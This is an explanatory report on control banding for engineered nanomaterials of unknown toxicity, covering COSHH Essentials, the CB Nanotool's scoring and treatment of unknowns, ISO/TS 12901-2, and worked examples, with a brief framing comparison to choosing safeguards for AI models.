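# Control banding for materials whose toxicity is unknown, and whether it can be applied to AI systems

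## Control banding and the missing toxicity data on nanomaterials

Control banding is a method for choosing how to protect people who work with hazardous substances. The user assigns the substance to one of a few bands by harmfulness and the task to one of a few bands by likely exposure, then looks up the protection in a table, such as ordinary ventilation, a fume hood or a sealed enclosure. The pharmaceutical industry developed the method for new drug compounds. Occupational hygienists, who control health hazards at work, later adapted it to engineered nanomaterials, which are materials deliberately made with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. In both fields, people have to choose the protection before anyone knows how toxic the substance is. AI developers face the same kind of decision when they choose safeguards for a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has established.

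The typical user of a control banding tool for nanomaterials is a chemist about to weigh a new powder. *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment* (Paik, Zalk and Swuste, 2008) describes such a case among five operations at two US Department of Energy laboratories. Researchers were making metal foams from dry nanoparticles of copper, nickel and silver. They knew that the particles were compact, insoluble and 1 to 10 nanometres across. They did not know how reactive the particles' surfaces were, or whether the particles caused cancer or mutations, damaged reproduction or harmed the skin. They knew more about the parent material (the same metals in forms larger than nanoscale), including that it was carcinogenic and a hazard to the skin. They weighed the powder in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that the worker reaches into through fixed gloves. In another operation,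 researchers weighed ceramic nanoparticles in a fume hood, which is open at the front.

### Why measuring the air does not settle it

To assess exposure to an ordinary dust, the hygienist uses a small pump to sample air from the worker's breathing zone, and a laboratory measures the dust concentration. The hygienist then compares the result with the occupational exposure limit, the airborne concentration that workers should not exceed, usually averaged over eight hours. If the result is too high, the employer adds controls until it falls below the limit.

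Paik and colleagues list four things that this procedure presupposes:

- the sampled air matches what the worker actually breathes;
- the hygienist knows the appropriate index of exposure, meaning which quantity in the air tracks the harm;
- analytical methods exist that can measure that quantity;
- someone has established the level at which the particles damage health.

Nanoparticles are easy to sample because they are close to molecules in size, so inertia and gravity hardly affect them and they follow the air into the sampler. Choosing an index of exposure is much harder. Hygienists usually weigh a dust, but several studies suggested that the total surface area of the particles predicts lung damage better than their mass, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) raised the number of particles as another candidate. The choice matters because a gram of 10-nanometre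 spheres has a hundred times the surface area of a gram of 1,000-nanometre spheres of the same material, and a million times as many particles.

Without agreement on what to measure, nobody can say that a suitable instrument exists. Paik and colleagues point to two commercial devices, one that counts particles and one that measures their surface area. Both respond to particles of up to 1,000 nanometres, with no cut-off at 100, so larger particles can dominate the reading.

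Paik and colleagues thought the last item on the list might be the largest barrier. In 2008 there were very few toxicological data from which to derive exposure limits for nanoparticles, and virtually no studies of exposed people. They treat the parent material's limit as a reasonable starting point, but nanoscale particles can differ greatly in toxicity from larger particles of the same substance. The technical specification on control banding from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Nanotechnologies — Occupational risk management applied to engineered nanomaterials* (2026), still includes a warning that most existing limits apply to bulk materials and can be inappropriate for nanoscale ones.

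Most chemicals, not just nanomaterials, lack occupational exposure limits. Safety+Health's *A look at control banding* cites a NIOSH figure that puts the share without one at almost 99%. Chemical companies keep synthesizing new substances, most of which never reach the market, and nobody is going to pay to fully evaluate each one and set a limit.

### Many substances, few kinds of protection

Control banding starts with the available protective measures. Workers may be exposed to thousands of substances, but hygienists have only a handful of standard ways to keep people from inhaling them. A user choosing among four options does not need to know the exact safe concentration, only a rough estimate that is good enough to choose between them.

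A material's control band depends on its hazard, which is its capacity to do harm, and on exposure, which is the amount that reaches a worker. The two need to be assessed separately. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are tubular particles of a kind that has caused inflammation and lesions in the lungs of rats, which is a reason to rate their hazard high. But nanotubes embedded in a fixed surface release no dust when somebody handles the piece, so exposure is very low. Exposure to a loose powder depends largely on its dustiness, which is how readily it becomes airborne when handled, and also on the amount in use.

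*History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) traces the sorting of risks into bands to work in the 1970s and 1980s on explosions, radiation, lasers and biological agents. Drug companies adopted it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when their new compounds were becoming more potent and production staff had to handle them while toxicological data were still scarce. The companies borrowed from the biosafety levels, four standard sets of laboratory precautions for increasingly dangerous microorganisms. They placed each compound in one of five hazard categories by comparing it with similar, better-known chemicals, and assigned particular equipment and working practices to each category. They had a large body of air measurements from their own operations, so they were much less uncertain about what the equipment could achieve than about how toxic the compound was.

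The British version was meant for a different audience, small and medium-sized firms, which employed about 90% of the British workforce. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health (COSHH) regulations required employers to assess chemical risks, but most of these firms had no hygienist to do it. An unpublished survey of 2,000 companies soon after the regulations came in found widespread ignorance of them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, outlined its scheme in a series of papers in 1998 and issued it as COSHH Essentials in 1999. Earlier schemes had based controls directly on toxicity. HSE added a prediction of exposure, and its developers deliberately kept the number of factors small so that a manager without training could use the scheme.

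The manager looks up the supplier's hazard statements on the label and safety data sheet, which place the substance in one of five hazard bands, A to E. The manager then judges how dusty the substance is (pellets are low, granules medium, and fine light powders high) and whether the task involves grams, kilograms or tonnes. HSE's current technical guide, *COSHH essentials*, gives a predicted concentration in air for each combination of dustiness and amount. An expert group set these predictions by professional judgement and also estimated the effect of the controls. Compared with general ventilation, local exhaust ventilation, which draws air away at the source, cuts the concentration about tenfold, and containment cuts it about a hundredfold. The recommended control is the mildest one that brings the predicted concentration down to the target range for the hazard band.

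The expert group predicted an airborne concentration of 0.1 to 1 milligram per cubic metre for a few grams of fine, light powder under general ventilation. The recommendations are as follows.

| Hazard band | Target for dust in air (mg per cubic metre) | Control for grams of a fine powder |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 1, up to 10 | General ventilation |
| B | above 0.1, up to 1 | General ventilation |
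| C | above 0.01, up to 0.1 | Local exhaust ventilation |
| D | below 0.01 | Containment |
| E | none | Specialist advice |

These four controls are listed in order of increasing strictness, and most later tools for nanomaterials keep this order in some form. General ventilation means a good supply of fresh air to the room together with good working practice. Local exhaust ventilation includes hoods and partial enclosures; in a laboratory it is usually a fume hood. Containment is a full enclosure such as a glovebox, though HSE allows for small breaches. Specialist advice is for cases where the table has no equipment to recommend. These include band E, which HSE keeps for effects such as genetic damage, the cancers arising from it, and allergy of the airways, for which no one can yet confidently name a level free of significant risk. Users also need specialist advice in lower bands when even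 containment would leave too much dust in the air.

The table also shows how much the answer depends on the toxicity data. The chemist with a few grams of fine powder knows the amount and can judge the dustiness, but could still receive any of the four answers, from working on a ventilated bench to calling in a specialist. Only the hazard band decides which, and for a new nanomaterial the hazard band is in doubt.

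### The move to nanomaterials

COSHH Essentials could not cover nanopowders without changes. It relies on hazard statements, and an untested material has none of its own. It also sets its targets for dust in mass per cubic metre, but what to measure for nanoparticles is unsettled.

Andrew Maynard, then chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, proposed a way around this problem in a January 2007 article. He kept the four controls but replaced the hazard statements with an index based on the material's shape, size, surface area and surface activity. He based the exposure index on dustiness and amount. Physical properties are often known when toxicity is not, as with the metal nanoparticles in the glovebox, and some of them affect how particles settle in the lungs and what they do there. Maynard offered this as a concept and did not supply a working tool.

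He did not regard banding as a replacement for toxicology either. EHS Today's *Nanotech Expert* reports that in the same period he was urging the US government to spend at least $100 million over two years on targeted risk research. By his count, only $11 million of the government's $1 billion annual budget for nanotechnology research went to environment, health and safety. Paik and colleagues quote him as saying that existing occupational hygiene "will get us 60 to 70 percent of the way".

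Paik and colleagues turned the concept into a spreadsheet, the CB Nanotool, and tried it on the five operations at the two laboratories. The French health and safety agency ANSES produced an expert report on its own tool in 2010. The agency's *Tool for control banding the risks associated with nanomaterials* recommends the approach when the hazard or exposure inputs to a risk assessment are uncertain. ISO published its specification, ISO/TS 12901-2, in 2014 and revised it in February 2026.

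### What the method leaves out

The control banding procedure in the 2026 edition has a fairly narrow scope. ISO designed it for inhalation, put guidance on protecting skin and eyes in a companion document, and excluded materials of biological origin. The procedure covers normal and reasonably predictable work, including cleaning and maintenance. It does not cover accidents, so a band chosen for weighing a powder does not apply if a chemist drops the jar.

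ISO also excludes safety management, the environment and transport, and it leaves explosion to a separate hazard assessment. Leaving out explosion could matter a lot for fine metal powders. Many metals and most organic materials can form explosive dust clouds, and finer particles generally ignite more easily and burn more violently. For many dusts this trend levels off at some tens of micrometres, far above the nanoscale, but nobody has established a size below which dust explosions cannot happen. A powder could therefore be in a low hazard band for inhalation and still be an explosion hazard.

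ISO describes the method as easy to understand and offers it to businesses and research organizations generally, but it also requires users to have proven skills in preventing chemical risk, and specifically in the risks of the type of material in question. They need these skills because banding a nanomaterial means making assumptions about information that is desirable but unavailable. HSE did not have to require such skills of small firms, because toxicologists had already done the classification behind each hazard statement. With a new nanomaterial, the user or whoever wrote the tool's rules has to exercise much of that judgement.

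### Three treatments of a missing datum

A control banding tool therefore needs rules for missing answers. For example, the form may ask whether the particles cause mutations when the chemist can only answer "unknown". The tool's designer has three broad options for handling this, and the tools for nanomaterials differ mainly in which they adopt.

One option is to ignore the missing property, so that it adds nothing to the hazard and the material is banded on whatever else the user knows. The original COSHH Essentials table had a similar default, which put any dust or vapour in A, the lowest band, unless its hazard statements placed it in another. This is sensible for a chemical that toxicologists have examined, because the absence of a serious hazard statement is then itself a finding. For a powder that nobody has tested, the same rule would treat a lack of studies as evidence of low toxicity,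 and the chemist would weigh it under general ventilation.

One option is to give an unknown property partial points, more than a low-hazard answer would get and fewer than a high-hazard one. Paik and colleagues chose this for the CB Nanotool, which gives an unknown property 75% of the points for the worst rating. They acknowledged that treating every unknown as a high hazard would be the most conservative policy, but judged it over-conservative and likely to burden the people managing the work unnecessarily.

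A **worst-case default** puts a material in the highest hazard band when the data needed to band it are missing. Under the table above, the few grams of untested powder would go to a specialist, even if the powder later proved harmless. The user can avoid this only by finding or producing the missing data.

Before anyone applied the method to nanomaterials, the developers of COSHH Essentials had considered the risk of recommending too much protection as well as too little. They thought excessive controls would make the scheme less credible and discourage firms from following it, which would leave workers exposed just as inadequate controls would. They chose to lean towards caution, but for substances whose toxicity had at least been classified. For an untested nanopowder, the way missing toxicity data are treated can determine whether the result is the lowest control band or the highest.

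## Scoring a task with the CB Nanotool

The CB Nanotool is a spreadsheet that assesses one task at a time, such as weighing a powder or machining a piece of foam. The user rates the material on 13 severity factors (how harmful it is) and the task on 5 probability factors (how likely workers are to be exposed). Each rating is worth a number of points, which add up to a severity score and a probability score, each out of 100. A table converts the two scores into one of four risk levels, each with its own control.

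Paik and colleagues published the points in 2008 and called the tool a pilot. In *Evaluating the Control Banding Nanotool*, Zalk, Paik and Swuste (2009) explained where the points came from and changed some of them. The revised set is now version 2.0.

### Severity: how harmful the material may be

The nanomaterial accounts for 70 of the 100 severity points and the parent material for 30. Paik and colleagues gave the nanomaterial more weight because particles at this scale usually behave very differently from the same substance in bulk. They also want users to rate the two independently. In the glovebox operation, for instance, the metals are rated carcinogenic in bulk form, but the nanoparticles are still rated "unknown". The pilot points are as follows.

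| Severity factor | Points by rating | Points if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterial: surface reactivity | High 10, medium 5, low 0 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial: particle shape | Tubular or fibrous 10, irregular 5, compact or spherical 0 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial: particle diameter | 1–10 nm 10, 11–40 nm 5, above 40 nm 0 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial: solubility | Insoluble 10, soluble 5 | 7.5 |
| Nanomaterial: cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazard (four factors) | Yes 7.5, no 0, for each | 5.625 each |
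| Parent material: occupational exposure limit | 10 for the strictest limits, falling in steps | 7.5 |
| Parent material: cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazard (four factors) | Yes 5, no 0, for each | 3.75 each |

A rating worth no points means only that the material has the least worrying rating available, not that it is safe in that respect.

Surface reactivity depends mainly on the free radicals that form at the particle's surface. Crystalline silica provokes a much stronger response than titanium dioxide, even at equal mass or surface area. To rate this factor properly, the user has to look for studies in which toxicologists exposed rats to the material, washed out their lungs and checked the fluid for signs of inflammation and tissue damage. No such studies will exist for a newly made powder.

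The other physical properties are easier to find out. The points for shape reflect the long record of scarring and cancer from asbestos fibres and the lung lesions that carbon nanotubes caused in animals. The diameter ranges come from a model of the human airways by the International Commission on Radiological Protection. In that model, a particle's chance of settling somewhere in the respiratory tract exceeds about 80% for diameters of 1 to 10 nanometres, 50% for 10 to 40 nanometres, and 20% for 41 to 100 nanometres. Solubility never scores zero, because insoluble particles can inflame the lungs and soluble ones can do harm after dissolving in the blood.

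The CB Nanotool has no separate factor for total surface area, although surface area may predict lung damage better than mass does. Zalk and colleagues left it out because it depends on the dose, whereas the severity factors describe the material itself. They argue that it still affects the result, since small or irregular particles and dusty tasks add points.

### What changed in version 2.0

The 2009 revision brought the number of severity factors to 15 by adding asthma to the toxic effects of both the nanomaterial and the parent material, because newer research suggested that some nanomaterials might cause it. Zalk and colleagues kept the total points for toxic effects the same, so each toxic effect of the nanomaterial is now worth 6 points instead of 7.5, and each toxic effect of the parent material is worth 4 instead of 5. They did not expect the changes to alter risk levels significantly.

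The 2009 paper also revises the pilot's ranges for the parent material's exposure limit. It first reprints the pilot's ranges, but these differ from the ones in the 2008 manuscript.

| Points | 2008 manuscript (µg per cubic metre) | Pilot ranges as reprinted in 2009 | Revised ranges, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10 | 0–1 | below 10 |
| 5 | 11–100 | 2–10 | 10–100 |
| 2.5 | above 100 | "<41–100" | 101–1,000 |
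| 0 | no such rating | above 100 | above 1,000 |
| 7.5 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The ranges in the 2008 manuscript cannot be the ones Paik and colleagues used for their pilot operations. They entered a limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre for the metals in the glovebox. Under the manuscript's ranges, that limit scores 10 points and brings the severity score to 70, but the manuscript's appendix gives 65. The reprinted ranges give 65 and also reproduce the other four severity scores. However, their entry "<41–100" leaves limits between 11 and 40 without a clear rating. It looks like a copying error from the diameter ranges, which contain the same figures. None of these discrepancies moves a pilot operation into a different severity band.

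The revised ranges are the ones to use. Sousa, Arezes and Silva (2021), in *Occupational Exposure to Ultrafine Particles in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, list them as part of version 2.0, which they applied at a company that coats metal parts. The revised ranges are a little stricter than the reprinted pilot ranges for materials with a known limit. A limit of 5 micrograms scores 10 points instead of 5, and a limit of 500 scores 2.5 instead of 0.

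### Probability: how likely exposure is

The probability points are the same in both versions.

| Probability factor | Points by rating | Points if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount used in the task | Above 100 mg 25, 11–100 mg 12.5, up to 10 mg 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Dustiness or mistiness | High 30, medium 15, low 7.5, none 0 | 22.5 |
| Workers with similar exposure | More than 15 15, 11–15 10, 6–10 5, 1–5 0 | 11.25 |
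| Frequency | Daily 15, weekly 10, monthly 5, less often 0 | 11.25 |
| Duration | Above 4 hours 15, 1–4 hours 10, 30–60 minutes 5, less 0 | 11.25 |

The amount covers only the nanomaterial, not any liquid or surface that holds it. Paik and colleagues point out that the thresholds suit research laboratories. In a factory that handles kilograms, every task would receive the full 25 points, so the factor would no longer distinguish between tasks.

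Dustiness carries the most weight of any factor in the tool and is the least precisely defined. The user estimates it relative to other tasks, based on knowledge of the operation and the state of the work surfaces before and after handling. Loose dry particles rate higher than clumped ones or particles in liquid. A bench that looks clean may still have particles on it, because particles of this size may not be visible. A particle counter can help, but Paik and colleagues don't specify which readings separate low from medium or medium from high.

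If a task produces no dust or mist, its dustiness is rated "none" and it goes into the lowest probability band, whatever the other four factors add up to. Paik and colleagues included this override for work such as handling nanotubes fixed to a surface or unstirred liquid suspensions. In their pilot, one nanotube operation scored 55 for probability, which would have called for containment, but the override reduced the requirement to a fume hood. A third-party reviewer objected that the override seemed to neglect exposure through the skin. Zalk and colleagues answered that particles reach the skin mainly through the air and from dusty surfaces, and that gloves can deal with the rest.

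### From two scores to a control

Each score falls into one of four bands, and the table gives the risk level.

| Probability score | Low severity (0–25) | Medium severity (26–50) | High severity (51–75) | Very high severity (76–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (0–25) | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 |
| Less likely (26–50) | RL1 | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 |
| Likely (51–75) | RL1 | RL2 | RL3 | RL4 |
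| Probable (76–100) | RL2 | RL3 | RL4 | RL4 |

RL1 calls for general ventilation, RL2 for a fume hood or other local exhaust ventilation, RL3 for containment, and RL4 for specialist advice.

Severity counts for more than probability in this table. A material of very high severity needs containment even when exposure is extremely unlikely, while one of low severity needs at most a fume hood even when exposure is probable. The first two rows are identical, so once a task is in the "less likely" band, reducing exposure further does not change the control.

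The layout follows COSHH Essentials with one row and one column fewer. In the workshop slides *Working With Engineered Nanomaterials*, Zalk, Chase and Paik (2018) defend the choice of four levels. They argue that two levels would be ideal but are impossible in a workplace. Three work like a traffic light, and people overuse the middle level, yellow. Five would be too prescriptive when so little is certain about the materials.

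### The 75% rule

The 75% rule for unknown answers applies to both severity and probability. Paik and colleagues had rejected full points as over-conservative. *Control Banding and Nanotechnology Synergist* (2010), a magazine article for hygienists by the tool's developers, explains that if every unknown counted as extremely dangerous, the outcome would almost always be the highest level of control. That level sends the user to a specialist, so the tool would be of little use for choosing between a fume hood and a glovebox.

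The choice of 75% is less principled, since the 2018 slides justify it by the results it produces. When every factor is unknown, the tool recommends containment, and if one factor then turns out to be high, it recommends consulting a specialist. The developers evidently thought these recommendations were right and picked a percentage that produced them.

The slides add that the rule gives users a reason to obtain missing data, since more information tends to lower the score. The points for toxic effects are consistent with this. In version 2.0, a nanomaterial gets 4.5 points if it is unknown whether it causes cancer. A negative finding lowers this to 0, while a positive one raises it only to 6.

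According to Zalk and colleagues, the 75% rule convinced most of the experts they consulted that the tool erred on the safe side. Remko Houba, a Dutch hygienist who reviewed the pilot, agreed with the weighting for unknowns. Some experts thought the tool was too permissive. The CB Nanotool allows some exposure in certain tasks, but one expert told the developers that Dutch companies most commonly accepted no exposure to nanomaterials because of the uncertainty.

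### How a Livermore team set the weights

Zalk and colleagues describe the weighting of the factors as the biggest challenge in developing the tool. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California met more than 20 times over six months, for about an hour each time. It was also drawing up the laboratory's first safety programme for nanomaterials, so only part of that time went on the tool. The members whom Zalk and colleagues list are:

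- the laboratory's medical director and the head of its medical programmes;
- the director of its centre for making and studying nanoscale materials;
- its specialist in nanotechnology safety, who is also a co-author of the 2009 paper;
- an environmental analyst, a safety instructor and an occupational hygienist.

The list contains no toxicologist.

The research literature gave the team a fairly consistent set of factors but much less guidance on how to weight them. When it gave no reason to rank one factor above another, the team usually gave them equal points. Shape and diameter together received 20 points, as did surface reactivity and solubility, because no study showed that either pair mattered more. The nanomaterial's toxic effects share 30 points equally, because the team reasoned that any one of them would lead to a stricter exposure limit. The team wanted the parent material to count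 for 30 points too, but with less weight on each toxic effect, so it assigned the remaining 10 points to the parent material's exposure limit.

For the probability score, the team started from Maynard's proposal, which used only dustiness and amount. It gave these two factors 55 of the 100 points and divided the other 45 equally among the number of workers, the frequency and the duration. Zalk and colleagues acknowledge that there was not enough research to settle these shares and that the team relied on hygienists' experience in the field. They describe the factors and weights in the whole tool as educated "guesses".

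Outside experts questioned some of the numbers. Several thought 10 points too few for the parent material's exposure limit, which is often the best-researched fact available. Zalk and colleagues replied that the effects that justify a strict limit, such as cancer, also earn points of their own. At a 2009 workshop in Cape Town, experts questioned the 15 points for the number of workers. A larger group makes it more likely that somebody is exposed, but does not change how much each person breathes in. The developers defended the points by citing Livermore's large research staff, but conceded that a small organization might do better to move them to other factors. The weights therefore partly reflect conditions at Livermore, though other organizations have adopted them. For example, Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Nanomaterial control banding risk assessment* offers a worksheet based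 on the 2008 tool with the 2009 changes. It recommends that someone with enough occupational hygiene experience guide the worksheet's use.

Because the tool adds up points, a material with one grave hazard can also get a low total if the other answers are reassuring. The developers do not discuss this. Take a nanomaterial that causes cancer but is insoluble, compact, larger than 40 nanometres, low in surface reactivity and free of other toxic effects, with a harmless parent material. Version 2.0 gives it 16 points, which is low severity, and in most tasks the recommended control would be general ventilation. A nanomaterial about which nothing is known would score 75. In COSHH Essentials, by contrast, a single serious hazard statement is enough to put a substance in a high band. Paik and colleagues do ask for expert judgement to check that the recommended control is appropriate, and a known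 carcinogen is an obvious case for it.

### When everything is unknown

If a user knows only that a task involves nanoparticles, every factor is "unknown" and both scores are 75. This means high severity and likely exposure, which give RL3, containment. Paik and colleagues report this result and say that a single "high" rating would then raise it to RL4. The other figures in this example and the next were calculated for this report using the points of version 2.0.

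A score of 75 is the top of its band, so one bad answer moves it into the next. The smallest possible increase is 1 point, when the parent material turns out to be a skin hazard and its 3 points for "unknown" become 4. Severity then rises to 76, which puts the task at RL4, and the user has to call in a specialist. A bad answer on probability has the same effect. If the task turns out to be a daily one, probability rises to 78.75, and high severity with probable exposure is also RL4.

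Favourable findings have much less effect. If the parent material proves harmless in every respect, severity falls only to 52.5, or to 55 if its exposure limit is between 101 and 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre. Both scores are still in the high band, and the recommended control is still containment. A user who starts with no information and looks up only the parent material can therefore make the result stricter but never milder. This may be reasonable, given how far nanoscale particles can differ from the bulk substance, but it weakens the claim that the rule rewards users for gathering information.

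Ordinary facts about the task are more helpful. If no more than five people do the work, less than once a month and for less than half an hour at a time, the probability score falls from 75 to 41.25. That moves the task to RL2, which calls for a fume hood, even if nothing more is known about the material.

### A small weighing task

Total ignorance is rare, because whoever plans a task usually knows how much powder it needs, who will do it and how often. In a more realistic case, three chemists handle 50 milligrams of a new powder once a week, for one to four hours. They know that the particles are insoluble, spherical and 20 nanometres across. They know nothing about the particles' surface reactivity, toxicity or dustiness, and they have not looked up the parent material.

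| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Surface reactivity | Unknown | 7.5 |
| Shape | Spherical | 0 |
| Diameter | 20 nm | 5 |
| Solubility | Insoluble | 10 |
| Five toxic effects of the nanomaterial | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Six factors for the parent material | Unknown | 22.5 |
| **Severity score** | **High** | **67.5** |
| Amount | 50 mg | 12.5 |
| Dustiness | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Workers | 3 | 0 |
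| Frequency | Weekly | 10 |
| Duration | 1–4 hours | 10 |
| **Probability score** | **Likely** | **55** |

High severity and likely exposure give RL3, so the chemists should work in a glovebox or another full enclosure. The pilot points give the same two scores, because the revision redistributed the toxicity points without changing their sum. If every unknown received full points, severity would be 85 and probability 62.5, which would give RL4. The developers' worry about defaulting to the worst rating is justified even for a small task with several known facts.

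Thirteen of the answers are "unknown", and the chemists could try to fill in any of them. The next table gives the effect of some possible findings.

| Finding | Severity | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 67.5 | 55 | RL3 |
| Dustiness is low | 67.5 | 40 | RL2 |
| Dustiness is medium | 67.5 | 47.5 | RL2 |
| Dustiness is high | 67.5 | 62.5 | RL3 |
| Surface reactivity is low | 60 | 55 | RL3 |
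| Surface reactivity is high | 70 | 55 | RL3 |
| The nanomaterial does not cause cancer | 63 | 55 | RL3 |
| The nanomaterial causes cancer | 69 | 55 | RL3 |
| The parent material is harmless in every respect | 45 | 55 | RL2 |
| The parent material is harmless and dustiness is low | 45 | 40 | RL1 |
| The particles are fibrous, not spherical | 77.5 | 55 | RL4 |

### Which information to get first

Dustiness is the only missing answer that can change the chemists' control by itself. Any other single finding would lower the severity score by at most 7.5 points or raise it by at most 2.5, which would leave it in the high band. A cancer study of the nanomaterial would take years and cost a great deal, and the tool would still recommend containment whatever the result. Assessing dustiness could change the recommendation from a glovebox to a fume hood. It could not lead to a stricter control, because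 even a high rating would leave the task at RL3.

The same holds for heavier use. If the three chemists handled more than 100 milligrams every day for over four hours, the probability score would be 77.5 with dustiness unknown, and they would need a specialist. If dustiness were rated medium or low, they would need containment instead. Dustiness changes the result only because the other facts about the task are known. If everything else were unknown, a low dustiness rating would reduce the probability score from 75 to 60 without changing the result.

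Zalk and colleagues recommend this order of work. They expect many users to enter "unknown" for dustiness in a first screening and to pay for measurements only if the resulting control is too restrictive. In a task they describe at Livermore, workers ground and shaped a nanomaterial product. The control the tool recommended was too expensive for the facility, and the employee filling in the form began to look for factors to adjust, such as the amount and the frequency. The hygienist suggested measuring the dust instead and brought in a counter for particles of 20 to 1,000 nanometres. It detected nothing above the background level, and the hygienist concluded that the existing controls were adequate. This type of counter would be a doubtful choice for the chemists' powder, whose particles are right at the lower limit of its range.

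The employee's first idea was sound in principle, since using less material less often reduces exposure. However, the score can also fall without a real reduction. If the chemists cut the amount in each operation to 10 milligrams, the probability score falls to 48.75 and the task drops to RL2. They could do this by counting five small weighings as separate operations while handling the same total amount of powder.

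The parent material is also worth checking early because doing so takes little effort. Its exposure limit may already be published, and Paik and colleagues name the US National Toxicology Program, the International Agency for Research on Cancer and the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists as sources for lists of carcinogens. If the parent material of the chemists' powder had been shown to have almost no toxic effects, the result would fall to RL2. If the powder also had low dustiness, the result would fall to RL1, which calls for general ventilation. A hygienist might well reject that advice, because nobody had tested the nanoparticles themselves for any toxic effect.

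Shape needs checking for the opposite reason. The chemists entered "spherical", perhaps from the supplier's description, and received no points for it. If an electron microscope showed fibres, severity would rise to 77.5 and they would need a specialist. Entering "unknown" would have given a score of 75, still in the high band, so a wrong "spherical" would have hidden the danger without allowing a milder control than "unknown".

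Sousa and colleagues applied the tool in a real workplace, where differences in exposure decided the result. They used it for particles that a laser coating process releases by accident, which is outside the tool's original purpose. They had no data on the nine nanomaterial factors, so they entered "unknown" for all of them. Severity was 72 for one metal powder and 63 for the other, both high, and was the same for every task with a given powder. The tasks differed in how long they exposed the worker. For both powders, removing and cleaning the finished part inside the machine scored RL4, and the two shorter tasks scored RL3. Sousa and colleagues caution that entering so many unknowns may have overstated the risk.

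## Assigning hazard, exposure and control bands under ISO/TS 12901-2

Under ISO/TS 12901-2, the user assigns the material to one of five hazard bands (A to E) and the task to one of four exposure bands (1 to 4), then reads one of five control bands (CB 1 to CB 5) from a table. The CB Nanotool adds up points instead. The current edition of the ISO document, *Nanotechnologies* (2026), is meant for both factories and laboratories, whereas the CB Nanotool's ranges suit research work with less than a gram of material.

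The procedure covers nanoparticle clumps larger than 100 nanometres and nanomaterials inside products that may later release them. It does not focus on particles that a process releases by accident, such as those that Sousa and colleagues assessed in metal coating, although ISO reminds employers that these can also harm health.

The bands and tables below come from the 2014 first edition of ISO/TS 12901-2. *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach* (Ramos and Almeida, 2023) reproduces and applies them at a Portuguese textile company.

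### Gathering information

ISO requires users to collect their data before they assign any band. Part of this is watching people do the actual work, which ISO gives to an occupational hygienist trained in control banding. The rest is a file on the material, for which ISO lists three kinds of information:

- identity, such as composition, surface chemistry and method of production;
- physical and chemical properties, such as particle size, solubility, dustiness, surface area and the tendency to form free radicals;
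- toxicity, from short-term poisoning to effects on genes and reproduction, together with any studies of exposed people.

The list comes from a testing programme for nanomaterials run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). ISO acknowledges that some of the data may be unavailable and that very few of the physical and chemical properties affect the bands. It still asks users to record as much as they can, in case medical problems appear later.

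### Setting the hazard band

To set the hazard band, the user evaluates all available data on the material, including its toxicity, how long the particles persist in the body, and how readily they reach the lungs, settle there and provoke a reaction. Ramos and Almeida summarize the five bands as follows.

| Hazard band | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | No significant risk to health |
| B | Slight hazard, slightly toxic |
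| C | Moderate hazard |
| D | Serious hazard |
| E | Severe hazard |

These descriptions are too vague to assign a material to a band. For ordinary chemicals, ISO (2014) starts from an International Labour Organization toolkit that sorts substances into five inhalation groups, A to E, and a separate group for skin hazards. It bases these groups on the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme behind the hazard statements on chemical labels. A substance that toxicologists have already classified therefore gets its band in much the same way as under COSHH Essentials. National rules can change the result, and ISO expects experienced professionals to evaluate the evidence.

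### Setting the exposure band

Exposure bands run from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). The band depends on the material's physical form, the amount, and how much dust or mist the process can generate. ISO has separate rules for making a nanomaterial, handling it as a powder, handling it in a liquid, and working with it inside a solid.

A company may buy a material as a powder, stir it into a liquid, fix it in a coating and then throw away the scraps, and workers' exposure differs at each stage. ISO therefore asks the user to describe the material's form at every stage of its life. According to Ramos and Almeida, liquids normally fall in exposure band 1 or 2, depending on the volume of liquid, the quantity of nano-objects in it and how easily the process makes an aerosol.

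Some activities release particles even from a material that is otherwise easy to contain. ISO names spraying, packaging, dumping and maintenance, and under the 2014 edition the inventory of operators' tasks should include starting and stopping the equipment. The number of workers and the frequency and duration of the task account for 45 of the 100 probability points in the CB Nanotool, but ISO does not list them among its critical elements for the exposure band. A task that lasts ten minutes a month could therefore get a much milder result from the CB Nanotool than from ISO's procedure.

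The user can also change the process before choosing equipment. The 2014 edition suggests handling nanomaterials in a liquid, paste or solid instead of as a dry powder, and avoiding high-energy processes.

### Reading the control band

The user combines the two bands in this table.

| Hazard band | Exposure band 1 | Exposure band 2 | Exposure band 3 | Exposure band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CB 1 | CB 1 | CB 1 | CB 2 |
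| B | CB 1 | CB 1 | CB 2 | CB 3 |
| C | CB 2 | CB 3 | CB 3 | CB 4 |
| D | CB 3 | CB 4 | CB 4 | CB 5 |
| E | CB 4 | CB 5 | CB 5 | CB 5 |

Each control band stands for a type of protection.

| Control band | Protection |
|---|---|
| CB 1 | Natural or mechanical general ventilation |
| CB 2 | Local ventilation, such as an extractor hood over a table or on a movable arm |
| CB 3 | Enclosed ventilation, such as a ventilated booth, a fume hood or a closed reactor that workers open regularly |
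| CB 4 | Full containment, such as a glovebox or a continuously closed system |
| CB 5 | Full containment and review by a specialist |

COSHH Essentials and the CB Nanotool have a single level for local exhaust ventilation. ISO splits it in two, with simple extractor hoods in CB 2 and fume hoods in CB 3. ISO's top level, CB 5, specifies which equipment to install as well as whom to call, whereas the top level of COSHH Essentials specifies no equipment.

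The hazard band affects the result more than the exposure band does. Going from the lowest to the highest exposure band makes the control one or two levels stricter, while going from hazard band A to E makes it three or four levels stricter. An error about toxicity can therefore change the control level more than an error about dust.

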